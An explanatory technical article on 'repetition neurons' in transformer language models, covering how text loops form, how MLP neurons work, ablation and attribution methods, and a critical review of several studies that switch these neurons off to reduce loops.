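# Repetition neurons in language models and what happens when they are ablated

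## Text loops, MLP neurons and how a neuron is switched off

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Sometimes it gets stuck in a loop and repeats the same words or the same list entry, often until it reaches its length limit. Repetition neurons are small units inside the model that become more active during these loops. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) named them in a study of translation errors, *Mitigating the Language Mismatch and Repetition Issues in LLM-based Machine Translation*. In *Repetition Neurons*, Hiraoka and Inui (2024) independently found such neurons in general text. When the two teams switched the neurons off, some of the loops disappeared.

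Most of this research relies on interventions, because high activity during a loop does not show that a neuron causes the loop. Researchers change the neuron, generate the text again and count the loops.

### How loops start and why they continue

Suppose a model writing a travel guide starts to loop: "The harbour is a short walk from the station. Boats leave every hour. Boats leave every hour. Boats leave every hour." The onset of the loop is the first token of the repeated phrase's second appearance, here the second "Boats". A loop can also repeat a list entry while the numbers increase, as in "14. Oslo, 15. Oslo, 16. Oslo". Studies define loops differently, so their loop rates are hard to compare.

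At each step, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a given prompt yields the same text every time. Sampling draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities, which the temperature setting adjusts. Roush, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Long-Context Generation Is a Sampling Problem (When You Turn Up the Heat)* that low temperatures concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, while temperatures above 1 spread it toward unlikely ones. Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, and top-p sampling keeps just enough of the most probable tokens to cover a share p of the probability, such as 90 percent.

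Loops are most common under greedy decoding and at low temperatures. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) ran open reasoning models on problems from an American high-school mathematics contest. At low temperature, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 percent of its responses, and one with 32 billion looped in 37 percent. Raising the temperature removed most loops, but Roush and colleagues found that at temperature 2, top-p sampling lets in so many unlikely tokens that the text is incoherent from the first paragraph. Moderate temperatures don't always prevent loops either. In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) found loops in Google's Gemma 4 models at the default temperature of 0.7.

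Once a loop starts, it reinforces itself, because each copy of a phrase makes another copy more probable. In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) pasted a sentence such as "I love oranges" into the context up to 100 times and recorded the probability that the model gave to the sentence's own tokens in each copy. Their model had 750 million parameters, and they used 1,000 sentences each from Wikipedia, books and strings of random tokens. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 percent of the tokens. With further copies, the average probability rose almost steadily and then levelled off. It rose faster for natural sentences than for random strings, and in general a sentence that was more probable to begin with reinforced itself more. Greedy decoding produces such high-probability sentences. Sampling helps because the sentences it produces are less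 probable at the outset, and because a random draw can leave the loop even when the repeated token is the most probable one.

Other models behave the same way. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions* (2023), repeating the sentence "Answer is A" raised the probability of "A" after "Answer is" from 0.03 to almost 1.0. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that listen and talk at once. The more often the experimenters inserted the word "purple", the more often the model said it over the next 20 seconds.

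It is less certain why models learn this. Human writers almost never repeat a whole sentence back to back; Xu and colleagues put the rate at 0.02 percent in their Wikipedia corpus. They suggest that the model learns a shortcut and copies whatever followed the same words last time. Pipis and colleagues point instead to rare repetitive documents in the training data, and they tested this idea on a small transformer trained to navigate a graph. When one training example in a thousand was a pure loop, the probability of continuing a loop rose toward 1 as the loop went on. Without those examples, it stayed roughly flat. This fits the training data, where a text that has already repeated itself ten times will nearly always do so again.

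Pipis and colleagues trace the start of a loop to steps that the model failed to learn. Suppose that in the training data the right next step has probability 0.7 and going back to an earlier step has probability 0.3. If the model cannot tell the right step from four wrong ones, it spreads the 0.7 evenly over those five options, giving each 0.14. Greedy decoding then goes back, because 0.3 is now the highest probability. A neuron could in principle help start the loop, only sustain it later, or respond to it without affecting it.

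### What a neuron is

These models are transformers, which consist of a stack of layers, typically a few dozen, each with an attention block and an MLP block. Many papers call the MLP (multi-layer perceptron) a feed-forward network, or FFN. The model keeps a running vector, the residual stream, for every token in the text. Each block computes something from this vector and adds the result to it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into logits for the next token.

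Only attention moves information from one token's position to another. An MLP block processes each position separately, so its neurons can respond to repetition only if attention has already brought in information about earlier tokens. Some attention heads, the parallel units that make up an attention block, can supply this information. An induction head finds an earlier copy of the current token and attends to the token that followed it. After "Boats leave every hour. Boats", it attends to "leave" and makes "leave" more probable as the next token. In *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) search for such heads by feeding the model a sequence of 50 random tokens repeated four times and measuring how much attention each head pays to earlier copies of the token that comes next. Random tokens carry no meaning,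 so a head with a high score must be matching patterns. Models also use these heads to learn a task from examples in the prompt, so disabling them to stop loops could impair that ability.

An MLP block takes the residual stream vector x through a wide hidden layer and back. (The formulas here leave out bias terms and a normalisation step.) In the plain form, which GPT-2 uses,

MLP(x) = W_down φ(W_up x)

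The matrix W_up turns x into a longer list of numbers. The function φ acts on each number separately; it lets large positive values through and flattens negative ones to about zero. W_down then turns the list back into a vector of the original length. Llama, Gemma, Qwen and many other recent models use a gated form with a second input matrix:

MLP(x) = W_down (φ(W_gate x) ⊙ W_up x)

where ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry. A neuron is one entry of the hidden list. Gemma-2B, a small Google model with 18 layers, has 16,384 neurons per layer and 294,912 in all.

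Multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers gives the sum of the matrix's columns, each weighted by the matching number. Write aₙ for the nth entry of the hidden list and wₙ for the nth column of W_down. Both formulas then become

MLP(x) = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + a₃w₃ + …

The activation aₙ is φ(uₙ · x) in the plain form and φ(gₙ · x) × (uₙ · x) in the gated form, where uₙ and gₙ are the nth rows of W_up and W_gate. After training, the column wₙ is fixed and only aₙ depends on the text, so the neuron only adds aₙ times wₙ to the residual stream.

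In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) used this sum to work out how a neuron changes a prediction. If e is the vector the model uses to compute a token's logit, the neuron adds aₙ(e · wₙ) to that logit. The token becomes more probable relative to other tokens if this term is positive, and less probable if it is negative. The term covers only the neuron's direct effect on the output. A neuron in a middle layer also changes the input to every later layer. Researchers disagree about whether single neurons have clear meanings.

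Papers use "activation" for two different numbers. Hiraoka and Inui define neurons as the outputs of the activation function. Taken literally, this means φ(gₙ · x) in a gated block, before it is multiplied by uₙ · x. Lazaridis and colleagues record the product, φ(gₙ · x)(uₙ · x). The two numbers can have different signs. φ never falls far below zero, but Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that the product is strongly negative when gₙ · x is large and positive while uₙ · x is large and negative. The neuron then subtracts its vector from the residual stream. From here on, "activation" means the product unless otherwise stated.

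### Switching a neuron off, up or around

Ablation removes a component's contribution. The usual way to ablate a neuron is zeroing, which sets its activation aₙ to 0. Amplification strengthens a neuron by adding a constant to its activation or multiplying it by a factor above 1. For example, Wang and colleagues doubled the activations of some translation neurons. A factor between 0 and 1 weakens the neuron, and a negative factor flips the activation's sign, which reverses the direction of the neuron's contribution.

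In a toy model whose residual stream has only two numbers, a gated neuron has the column w = (0.4, −0.2) and the repeated token has e = (1, −0.5), so e · w = 0.5. At position A, φ(g · x) = 2 and u · x = 1.5, so the activation is 3. At position B, φ(g · x) is again 2 but u · x = −1, so the activation is −2.

| Intervention | Vector added at A | Effect on logit at A | Vector added at B | Effect on logit at B |
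|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, −0.6) | +1.5 | (−0.8, 0.4) | −1.0 |
| Zeroing | (0, 0) | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| Adding 1 to the product | (1.6, −0.8) | +2.0 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.5 |
| Adding 1 to the output of φ | (1.8, −0.9) | +2.25 | (−1.2, 0.6) | −1.5 |
| Multiplying by 2 | (2.4, −1.2) | +3.0 | (−1.6, 0.8) | −2.0 |
| Multiplying by 0.5 | (0.6, −0.3) | +0.75 | (−0.4, 0.2) | −0.5 |
| Multiplying by −1 | (−1.2, 0.6) | −1.5 | (0.8, −0.4) | +1.0 |

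If the repeated token had a probability of 0.80 at A and no other logit changes, zeroing the neuron lowers that probability to 0.47 and inverting its sign lowers it to 0.17. At 0.47 the token may well still be the most probable one, in which case greedy decoding still repeats it. At B the neuron lowers the repeated token's logit, so zeroing it makes the token more probable. The definition of "activation" also matters at B, because adding 1 to the product raises the logit, while adding 1 to the output of φ lowers it. Zeroing has the same effect under both definitions.

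Setting a neuron to zero can also remove activation that the model uses in ordinary text. If the neuron's activation is usually around 2 in such text, later layers may depend on that contribution. Doan and colleagues list plain zeroing as a limitation of their study and suggest graded scaling as an alternative.

Experiments also differ in when they intervene. Hiraoka and Inui zero their neurons only from the onset on, so the model processes everything before the loop as usual. To provoke loops, they add 1.0 to the activations from the 51st token on. Lazaridis and colleagues edit the weights permanently by multiplying the column wₙ by a factor. Because the neuron contributes aₙ times wₙ, this is equivalent to multiplying its activation by the same factor at every token of every text, including the prompt. A permanent edit can therefore prevent a loop from starting, whereas an intervention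 at the onset can only stop one that has begun, but the permanent edit can also do damage in texts that would never have looped. Scaling the column cannot reproduce the effect of adding a constant to the activation, because the constant adds a vector even where the activation is zero.

### Random controls and perplexity

Suppose 100 texts loop, and only 70 still loop after a researcher zeroes 500 neurons. Those neurons may drive loops, or any disturbance of that size might stop some texts from looping, since a single different token can end a loop. A random control helps to tell these explanations apart. The researcher applies the same intervention to the same number of randomly chosen neurons and counts again. Random interventions can change repetition in either direction. Doan and colleagues found that ablating random attention heads also reduced repetition to some extent, and when Hiraoka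 and Inui strengthened random neurons, many texts began to loop.

In one of the stricter controls, Lazaridis and colleagues draw random neurons from the same layers as the selected ones, apply the same operation, and repeat this with five draws per model. The match is still imperfect, because researchers often select repetition neurons for a jump in activation when repetition begins, while most neurons are nearly inactive at any given token. Zeroing a random set therefore usually removes less from the residual stream than zeroing the selected set. To call the selected neurons causal, researchers must at least show that ablating them has a larger effect than ablating a random set.

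An intervention that stops loops may break something else, and a cheap first check is perplexity. Take a text by human writers, have the model predict it token by token, and note the probability pᵢ that it gave to each token that actually came next. Over N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log pᵢ)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, the same uncertainty as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better. Hiraoka and Inui compute it on WikiText-2, a standard set of Wikipedia articles, with different numbers of neurons turned off or up. Because this perplexity is an average over ordinary prose, it can stay low while the model loses a skill that few of those tokens require, such as following a pattern in the prompt's examples. Perplexity is also no use for judging the model's own output,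 because deep in a loop the model gives every next token a probability close to 1, which makes the perplexity of that text close to 1 as well.

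## The first repetition neurons: translation errors in Llama 2

Wang and colleagues came across repetition neurons while trying to fix errors in machine translation. They used Llama-2-7B, a model Meta released in 2023, which has 32 layers of 11,008 neurons each, or 352,256 in all. They had it translate between English and German and between English and Chinese, in both directions, using the yearly test sets of WMT, a machine-translation conference. Sometimes the model answered in the wrong language, and sometimes it got stuck in a loop. They counted a translation as a loop if it reached the limit of 400 tokens and repeated some substring until the end.

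With no example translation in the prompt, the model used the wrong language in 45 percent of its English-to-German answers. The researchers therefore studied loops with one example in the prompt, where such answers were rare. Loops were also rare, ranging from 0.18 percent of translations (German to English) to 1.46 percent (English to Chinese), but they ruined the translations they occurred in. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many short word sequences it shares with a human one. From English to Chinese, translations with neither error had a BLEU score of 29.5, while those that looped had a score of 2.1.

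Wang and colleagues also tried to correct the model through its attention heads. They averaged the outputs of the heads that mattered most for translation and added the sum to the residual stream. In Chinese-to-English translation, this cut wrong-language answers by 73 percent but made loops almost six times as common. To address the loops, they turned to MLP neurons.

### Scoring a neuron by its effect on a probability

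The scoring method comes from *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021). Dai, Dong and colleagues looked for neurons behind single facts in BERT, an older model that fills in blanks. For the prompt "The capital of Ireland is __", they scored how much each neuron contributed to the probability of "Dublin". Zeroing the neurons selected by this score, about four per fact, lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29 percent on average. Zeroing neurons chosen by high activation alone lowered it by only 1.5 percent.

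The score uses integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, developed to divide a network's output among its inputs. Let f(v) be the probability of the target text when neuron n has activation v and nothing else changes on the way in. If the neuron's actual activation is aₙ, its attribution score is

Attr(n) = aₙ × ∫₀¹ f′(αaₙ) dα

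As α goes from 0 to 1, the activation rises from zero to its actual value, and the integral averages the slope of f along the way. The slope at the actual value alone can be misleading. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2 the slope is zero, even though raising the input from 0 to 2 raises the function from 0 to 1.

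They also show that when only one input changes, its attribution equals the full change in the output. For a single neuron this means

Attr(n) = f(aₙ) − f(0)

The score is therefore the probability that the target text would lose if someone zeroed that neuron alone. In the toy model of the previous section, zeroing the neuron at position A lowered the repeated token's probability from 0.80 to 0.47, so its attribution score is 0.33. (Multiplying the activation by the slope at the end point, a cheaper score that Lazaridis and colleagues later used on Gemma 4, gives 0.24.)

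Wang and colleagues approximate the integral with 20 steps. One backward pass gives the slopes for all neurons at once, so scaling a whole layer together takes much less computation than testing 352,256 neurons one by one. But with this shortcut, only the sum of the layer's scores matches the change in probability. Even exact scores would not predict the effect of zeroing several neurons together, because the combined effect may differ from the sum of the individual effects.

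### Separating the loop from the phrase

Wang and colleagues applied the score to loops by splitting each looping translation at the repeated phrase. In the earlier example, "The harbour is a short walk from the station. Boats leave every hour. Boats leave every hour," the repetition score measures how much a neuron raises the probability of the second "Boats leave every hour" when the text already contains the first.

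A neuron could earn a high repetition score simply because it promotes words like "boats" in any text about a harbour. The researchers therefore computed a comparison score for the same phrase at its first, normal appearance, where the context ends at "station". They then chose the neurons as follows:

1. Average both scores over all looping translations in the WMT 2022 data.
2. List the 300 neurons with the highest repetition scores and the 300 with the highest comparison scores.
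3. Remove from the repetition list every neuron that is also on the comparison list.
4. Take the five remaining neurons with the highest repetition scores and set their activations to zero while the model translates.

The comparison score rules out neurons that strongly support the phrase whether or not it has appeared before, for instance because they promote its topic, its grammar or the target language. It doesn't rule out neurons that support copying in general, including copying that a translator needs to do, such as repeating a name that recurs in the source text.

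The cut by rank is also crude. A neuron ranked 301st on the comparison list stays in, even if it supports the first appearance almost as much as the neuron ranked 300th. A neuron on both lists drops out, even if it matters far more for the second copy than for the first. Subtracting one score from the other would have avoided both problems. Because the repetition score covers only the second copy, it favours neurons that help the model enter a loop over neurons that matter only by the tenth copy.

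### From percentages to translations

The researchers chose the neurons using the 2022 data and tested them on the held-out 2023 data. Zeroing the five neurons lowered the share of looping translations by 8.57 percent from Chinese to English, by 4.11 percent from English to Chinese and by 27.66 percent from English to German.

They then reasoned that the neurons responsible for loops should be the same in every language, so they kept only those found in every language setting. Dai and colleagues had similarly kept neurons shared by several wordings of one fact. With the remaining neurons, the reduction for Chinese-to-English translation rose to 25.71 percent. Across the four translation directions, the reduction ranged from 19 to 39 percent, and BLEU hardly changed.

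Because so few translations looped to begin with, these percentages stand for small numbers. Multiplying the published ratios by the test-set sizes in the paper's appendix gives approximate counts:

| Direction | Test prompts | Loops before | Loops after | Change in loop ratio | Relative change in BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 2,745 | 5 | 3 | −38.9% | +0.7% |
| English to German | 3,342 | 47 | 34 | −27.7% | +0.4% |
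| Chinese to English | 11,856 | 42 | 31 | −25.7% | +0.5% |
| English to Chinese | 12,444 | 182 | 147 | −19.2% | −0.2% |

The largest percentage thus represents two translations. For Chinese to English, the original 8.57 percent reduction amounts to three or four translations, and intersecting the neurons removed about seven more. For English to German, intersecting made no difference.

As a rule of thumb, the difference between two independent counts of rare events varies by chance by about the square root of their sum. The drop from English to Chinese is 35, with a chance variation of 18, and the drop from English to German is 13, with a chance variation of 9. No single direction has a drop of twice the chance variation, which is roughly the usual standard for statistical significance, but the four directions combined do, with a drop of 61 and a chance variation of 22. The counts therefore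 give some support to an overall reduction of about a fifth, but they aren't enough to establish that the edit works better in one direction than in another.

This estimate is rough because the translations are not independent. Each source sentence appears five or six times in the test set with different example translations, so one awkward sentence can cause several loops. All five German-to-English loops could come from the same sentence. The original and edited models translated the same prompts, so counting how many loops stopped and how many new ones started would be a more sensitive test, but the paper reports only the net ratios.

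The stable BLEU scores mainly show that the edit did little harm to the other translations. Loops made up at most 1.5 percent of the output, so even removing all of them could not have raised the average much.

A test with other prompts gives stronger evidence. Wang and colleagues reworded the English-to-Chinese prompt in five ways, for example as a question asking for the translation, and zeroed the same intersected neurons. Loops fell by 47 to 61 percent. If the test set was the same size, that is 80 to 100 fewer loops per wording, well beyond chance variation. Oddly, zeroing the neurons reduced loops more with these prompts than with the one used to find them, and Wang and colleagues do not explain why.

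The researchers also tried choosing separate neurons for each looping translation. When they scored neurons only on the first repeated token, zeroing them removed 61 to 65 percent of the loops in three translation directions and a third of those from German to English. Scoring on the whole repeated phrase removed only 0 to 35 percent. They concluded that the method changes a single token rather than a whole stretch of text, and that changing one repeated token is often enough to prevent the loop. They chose and tested these neurons on the same translations, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on new text.

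The researchers compared their attention heads with random heads, but did not compare their neurons with random neurons in any of these experiments. The nearest substitute is a test in which they doubled the activations of five neurons selected for correct translation. In the 7B model, this did not reduce loops in any translation direction, and it added about ten from English to Chinese. Disturbing neurons therefore does not always reduce loops, but doubling activations is a different operation from zeroing them.

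Ordinary training with LoRA, which fine-tunes a small set of added weights, cut loops by 74 to 78 percent when translating between English and German, but changed them by about 10 percent or less between English and Chinese. It also lowered German-to-English BLEU by 9 percent.

### The larger model and the general benchmarks

In Llama-2-13B, editing the intersected neurons had no overall effect: the model produced about 200 loops both before and after. Loops fell from 2 to 0 in German-to-English translation and from 29 to 25 in English-to-German. They stayed at about 160 in English-to-Chinese and rose from 11 to 17 in Chinese-to-English. (The BLEU scores suggest that the paper's table swapped the two Chinese directions, and these counts correct for that.) The version without intersection did slightly better, with about 187 loops in total.

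Doubling the translation neurons shared by the directions reduced the total much further, to about 150, even though the researchers had not selected those neurons for their role in loops. So in this model, targeting neurons selected for repetition worked no better than targeting neurons selected for something else.

Wang and colleagues call the method unstable for loops and suggest two possible reasons. Repetition may be more complicated than the method assumes, or the theory behind knowledge neurons may be too simple. They cite *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) for the second reason, which criticizes the idea that MLP neurons store facts as well as simple patterns.

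To check for side effects, they ran the edited 7B model on five multiple-choice benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and truthfulness. The largest change was on MMLU, a broad test of school and professional subjects, where accuracy rose from 45.9 to 46.1 percent. Answering multiple-choice questions requires little copying, so these benchmarks would probably not reveal damage to useful repetition.

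### How many neurons the study switched off

The researchers intersected the top 300 repetition neurons of each language setting. For the 7B model, this left five neurons, listed in the appendix. They lie in layers 7, 8, 10, 15 and 16, counting from 0 to 31, all in the first half of the network or just past its middle. The 2022 German-to-English data contained no loops, so the intersection must have used only the other three directions. For the same reason, one appendix table leaves the German-to-English result blank, while the main table reports the 39 percent reduction.

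Three unrelated lists of 300 neurons out of 352,256 would almost never share even one, so the overlap of five is unlikely to be chance. But the five may not be specific to loops. Neurons that matter for every translation would also recur, and the appendix does not state whether the researchers removed the comparison neurons before intersecting the lists. A passage on computing requirements gives the number of edited neurons as 31 instead of five, without explaining the difference.

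Wang and colleagues' ranked lists each contained 300 neurons, but they zeroed only five, or 31 if the passage on costs is right. Hiraoka and Inui later described this work as selecting "only the top 300 neurons" and suggested that 300 might be too few for larger models. Their description implies a far larger intervention than the one that produced the reductions in the 7B model. Hiraoka and Inui also replaced the attribution score with a simpler comparison of activations before and after the onset, which Doan and colleagues then adopted.

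## Finding neurons by comparing activations before and after a loop begins

Hiraoka and Inui's comparison of activations measures how strongly a neuron responds to a loop, whereas the attribution score measures how much the neuron raises the probability of the repeated text. The comparison needs only one forward pass per text and no gradients.

Hiraoka and Inui published the study at the 2025 NAACL conference on computational linguistics. It covers four models with about two to three billion parameters each: Google's Gemma-2B, EleutherAI's Pythia-2.8B, Meta's LLaMA-3.2-3B, and LLM-jp-3-1.8B from a Japanese research collaboration.

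| Model | Main language | Layers | Neurons per layer | Neurons in all | Top 0.5 percent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | English | 18 | 16,384 | 294,912 | 1,475 |
| Pythia-2.8B | English | 32 | 10,240 | 327,680 | 1,638 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | English | 28 | 8,192 | 229,376 | 1,147 |
| LLM-jp-3-1.8B | Japanese | 24 | 7,168 | 172,032 | 860 |

### Collecting texts that loop

For each model, Hiraoka and Inui built a set of 1,000 texts in which the model itself had fallen into a loop:

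1. Draw the first ten tokens at random, at a temperature of 1, so that the texts start differently.
2. Let the model continue with greedy decoding.
3. Keep the text only if some sequence of ten tokens occurs three times at equal intervals within 100 tokens.
4. Mark the onset, and discard the text if fewer than 50 tokens lie on either side of it.

Doan and colleagues used the same method on the larger Llama-3.1-8B, but they capped each text at 200 tokens and counted the final 50 tokens from the last repetition instead of from the onset.

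Such texts are easy to find. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, cut 16,000 human-written sentences to their first 50 characters and had a Pythia model continue them with greedy decoding. They found repetition in 82 percent of the continuations, using a looser test for loops.

The ten-token rule covers loops of very different lengths. If a four-token phrase repeats back to back, the same ten tokens recur every four tokens, so the text qualifies after 18 tokens of looping. Longer loops qualify only if the repeats start at most 45 tokens apart, because three copies of a ten-token sequence must fit within 100 tokens. The rule misses most loops that contain a running count, such as "14. Oslo, 15. Oslo, 16. Oslo", because the changing numbers keep any ten tokens from matching.

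The published examples show that models often begin to loop gradually. In one text, Gemma-2B wrote that it had been using the same flour and water, then the same method, the same oven and the same technique, before getting stuck on "the same everything". LLM-jp counted down through the instalments of a series, describing each as the continuation of the one before, until it reached instalment zero and repeated that line. In both cases the text just before the loop began was already repetitive, though not word for word.

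### The activation-difference score

Write aₙ(x, t) for the activation of neuron n at token t of text x, and s for the onset in that text. In this section, "activation" has Hiraoka and Inui's meaning, the output of the function φ. They average each neuron's activation over the 30 tokens before the onset and over the 30 tokens starting at the onset, across all 1,000 texts:

beforeₙ = 1/(1,000 × 30) × Σₓ [aₙ(x, s − 30) + … + aₙ(x, s − 1)]

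afterₙ = 1/(1,000 × 30) × Σₓ [aₙ(x, s) + … + aₙ(x, s + 29)]

The activation-difference score is

Δₙ = afterₙ − beforeₙ

Each mean covers 30,000 tokens. Hiraoka and Inui rank the neurons by Δₙ and call the top K repetition neurons. K varies between experiments, so the term has no fixed cut-off. A neuron that becomes less active once the loop begins has a negative score, so they don't select it, although its lower activity could also help sustain the loop.

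This invented example uses a single text about the harbour, two neurons called P and Q, and windows of five tokens instead of 30, counting the full stop as a token. The onset is the second "Boats", so the window before it contains the first "Boats leave every hour." and the window starting there contains the second.

| Neuron and window | Boats | leave | every | hour | . | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
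| P, before | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| P, after | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Q, before | 2.0 | 3.5 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| Q, after | 3.0 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |

P scores 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 and Q scores 3.3 − 2.6 = 0.7, so Q ranks higher, but P looks more like a loop detector. P is almost inactive during the first copy and stays inactive at the second "Boats", when a single repeated word could still be a coincidence. It then becomes active as the rest of the sentence repeats. Q is active throughout, and at two of the five tokens it is less active in the second copy than in the first.

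### A few neurons that rise with the loop

In all four models, only a few neurons had very high scores. Most neurons are inactive at any given token, and a neuron that is inactive in both windows scores about zero.

Another method also needs only a few neurons to recognise a loop. In *Rewriting or Reweighting?*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers to detect repetition from MLP activations in 23 models from the Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Llama families. A penalty during training pushed most of each classifier's weights to zero, leaving 20 to 61 neurons per model. The classifiers were 97 to 99 percent accurate on held-out text. These counts don't show how many neurons respond to loops, because the penalty also removes neurons that carry redundant information.

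Hiraoka and Inui plotted the activations of the four top-scoring neurons in Gemma-2B at each token, averaged over the 1,000 texts. The activations kept rising through the 30 tokens after the repetition began, which resembles the self-reinforcement that Xu and colleagues measured. Hiraoka and Inui suggest that the neurons are "skill neurons", which lead the model to treat copying the earlier text as its task, much as it learns a task from examples in a prompt.

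The average activation can rise steadily even if the neurons switch on abruptly in each text. Suppose a neuron switches fully on as soon as the second copy of a phrase is complete. That happens four tokens after the copy begins if the phrase has four tokens, and 25 tokens after if it has 25. The neuron's average activation over texts with phrases of many lengths would therefore climb gradually. Lining up the texts by the number of completed copies, instead of by tokens, would distinguish this from a gradual rise within each text.

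Mahaut and Franzon lined up their texts in this way to study attention heads. In loops that arose naturally in Pythia-1.4B, two heads' support for the repeated token increased only slightly at first, then jumped at about the point where the context contained two identical copies. If heads like these supply the information that repetition neurons respond to, the neurons may also switch on fairly abruptly.

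### Two peaks across the layers

Hiraoka and Inui counted how many of the top 0.5 percent of neurons in each model fell in each layer. The last layer had the most in all four models, and the middle layers had a second, smaller peak. An even spread would have put about 82 in each of Gemma-2B's 18 layers. Doan and colleagues later used the same score on Llama-3.1-8B and found that the top 1,000 neurons, about 0.2 percent of the total, were concentrated in the deeper layers. In Gemma-7B, a larger version of Gemma-2B, the neurons were mainly in the last layer.

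Hiraoka and Inui propose that neurons in the middle-layer peak detect the repeating pattern, and those in the last-layer peak make the model copy it. This fits the structure of a transformer, because no block follows the last layer, so its neurons can only change the logits. But that is true of every last-layer neuron, so a neuron's position cannot show that it drives copying. Hiraoka and Inui list the difference between the two groups as an open question, and ablations by Doan and colleagues later challenged the proposed roles.

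The last-layer peak could also have a simpler cause, which is that loops are predictable. Deep in a loop, the model gives one next token a probability close to 1. Some last-layer neurons may become active whenever the next token is this predictable, including in a famous quotation or a standard legal clause, and they would score highly here too. Comparing the loops with equally predictable text that doesn't repeat itself would show how much of the peak is due to repetition itself.

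In Gemma-2B, the distribution of repetition neurons across layers hardly changed when Hiraoka and Inui repeated the analysis with as few as 50 texts and as many as 5,000. They conclude that small and large datasets yield similar sets of neurons, but two different sets could have the same number of neurons in each layer. Counting how many neurons the sets share would settle whether they are similar.

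The length of the window matters more. Hiraoka and Inui tried windows from 5 to 50 tokens and found roughly the same distribution for all windows of 15 tokens or more. Very short windows probably differ because they end before the model has seen much evidence of a loop. If the repeated phrase is 20 tokens long, a five-token window covers only the first quarter of the second copy.

In *Uncovering Uncontrolled Repetition through Residual Stream Dynamics*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) place the first signs of a loop in layers much closer to the input. They argue that earlier methods detect repetition only once it is strongly active, which favours middle and late layers. Using adversarial images and prompts, they provoked loops in a vision-language model, a text-only model and a reasoning model. They compared what each attention and MLP block added to the residual stream at corresponding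 points in successive copies of the repeated text. By their score, layers 0 to 3 stood out in the loops and layers 9 to 18 in normal output. When a request legitimately called for repetition, the pattern resembled normal output.

These results can both be right because the two scores measure different things. Hiraoka and Inui's score is high where a neuron's activation rises. Zhang and colleagues select the layer where the change from one copy to the next is smallest relative to normal output, and where this change also varies little across neighbouring layers. Early layers respond mostly to the current token, so they may add almost the same vector each time simply because the token is the same. The test with legitimate repetition is evidence against this explanation if those outputs repeated as densely as the loops did.

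### Neurons and attention heads in the same layers

MLP neurons depend on attention for information about earlier tokens, so Hiraoka and Inui compared the layers containing repetition neurons with those containing induction heads and "self-finding" heads. The layers overlapped only partly. Self-finding heads attend to an earlier copy of the current token.

Partial overlap is weak evidence either way. A head's output stays in the residual stream and is part of the input to every later layer, so a neuron in the last layer could respond to a head many layers below. A head and a neuron in the same layer may also be unrelated. Disabling the heads and measuring whether the neurons' activations still rise at the onset would be a more direct test.

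The usual search for induction heads, which uses repeated random tokens, may also miss some of the heads that matter in loops that models enter by themselves. Mahaut and Franzon compared loops that Pythia fell into after ordinary text with loops that followed a prompt already containing two copies of the phrase. The model produced the same repeated tokens in both conditions, but used partly different heads.

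They measured how much each head favoured the next token of the loop over the most likely token that would break it. Two heads, in layers 4 and 9, supported both natural and prompted loops. A head in layer 8 supported natural loops but worked against prompted ones, and a head in layer 10 supported only prompted ones. Many other heads also gave natural loops a little support. If repetition neurons take input from these scattered heads, they need not be in the same layers as the strongest induction heads.

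### What else could raise a neuron's score

The rest of this argument is reasoning about the method, supported by other studies where possible. The score doesn't account for how much a neuron's activation normally varies. In the example, Q's activation rises by 0.7, which is less than its standard deviation of about 1.1 in the first window. P's rises by 0.5, about eight times its standard deviation of about 0.06. With 30,000 tokens per window, a rise like Q's would not be a sampling fluke, but it would be little help in telling whether a particular text is looping. If neurons in the last layer have larger activations in all kinds of text, that alone could put more of them on the list.

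Other studies avoid the problem by using measures that ignore the scale of the activations. Wang, Yang and colleagues standardised each neuron's values. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on protein sequences, used the probability that a neuron is more active at a randomly chosen position inside a labelled region than at one outside it. Rescaling the neuron's activations does not change this probability. In the middle and late layers, a substantial share of the neurons matched regions where the protein repeats itself. These repeats occur in natural proteins, so the result concerns recognising repetition rather than runaway loops, but it suggests that the concentration in deeper layers may not be just an effect of larger activations.

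The score also omits the neuron's output column. If P's column has length 2 and Q's has length 0.5, P's rise adds a vector of length 1.0 to the residual stream and Q's adds one of length 0.35, so their order reverses again. In the gated models, Hiraoka and Inui's definition of activation also leaves out the factor u · x. When that factor is close to zero, a large rise in φ has almost no effect.

Wang, Yang and colleagues handle this by measuring each neuron's share of what its MLP block adds. With m for the block's whole output, and aₙ now standing for the full activation that multiplies the column wₙ, the share is

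νₙ = (aₙwₙ · m) / (m · m)

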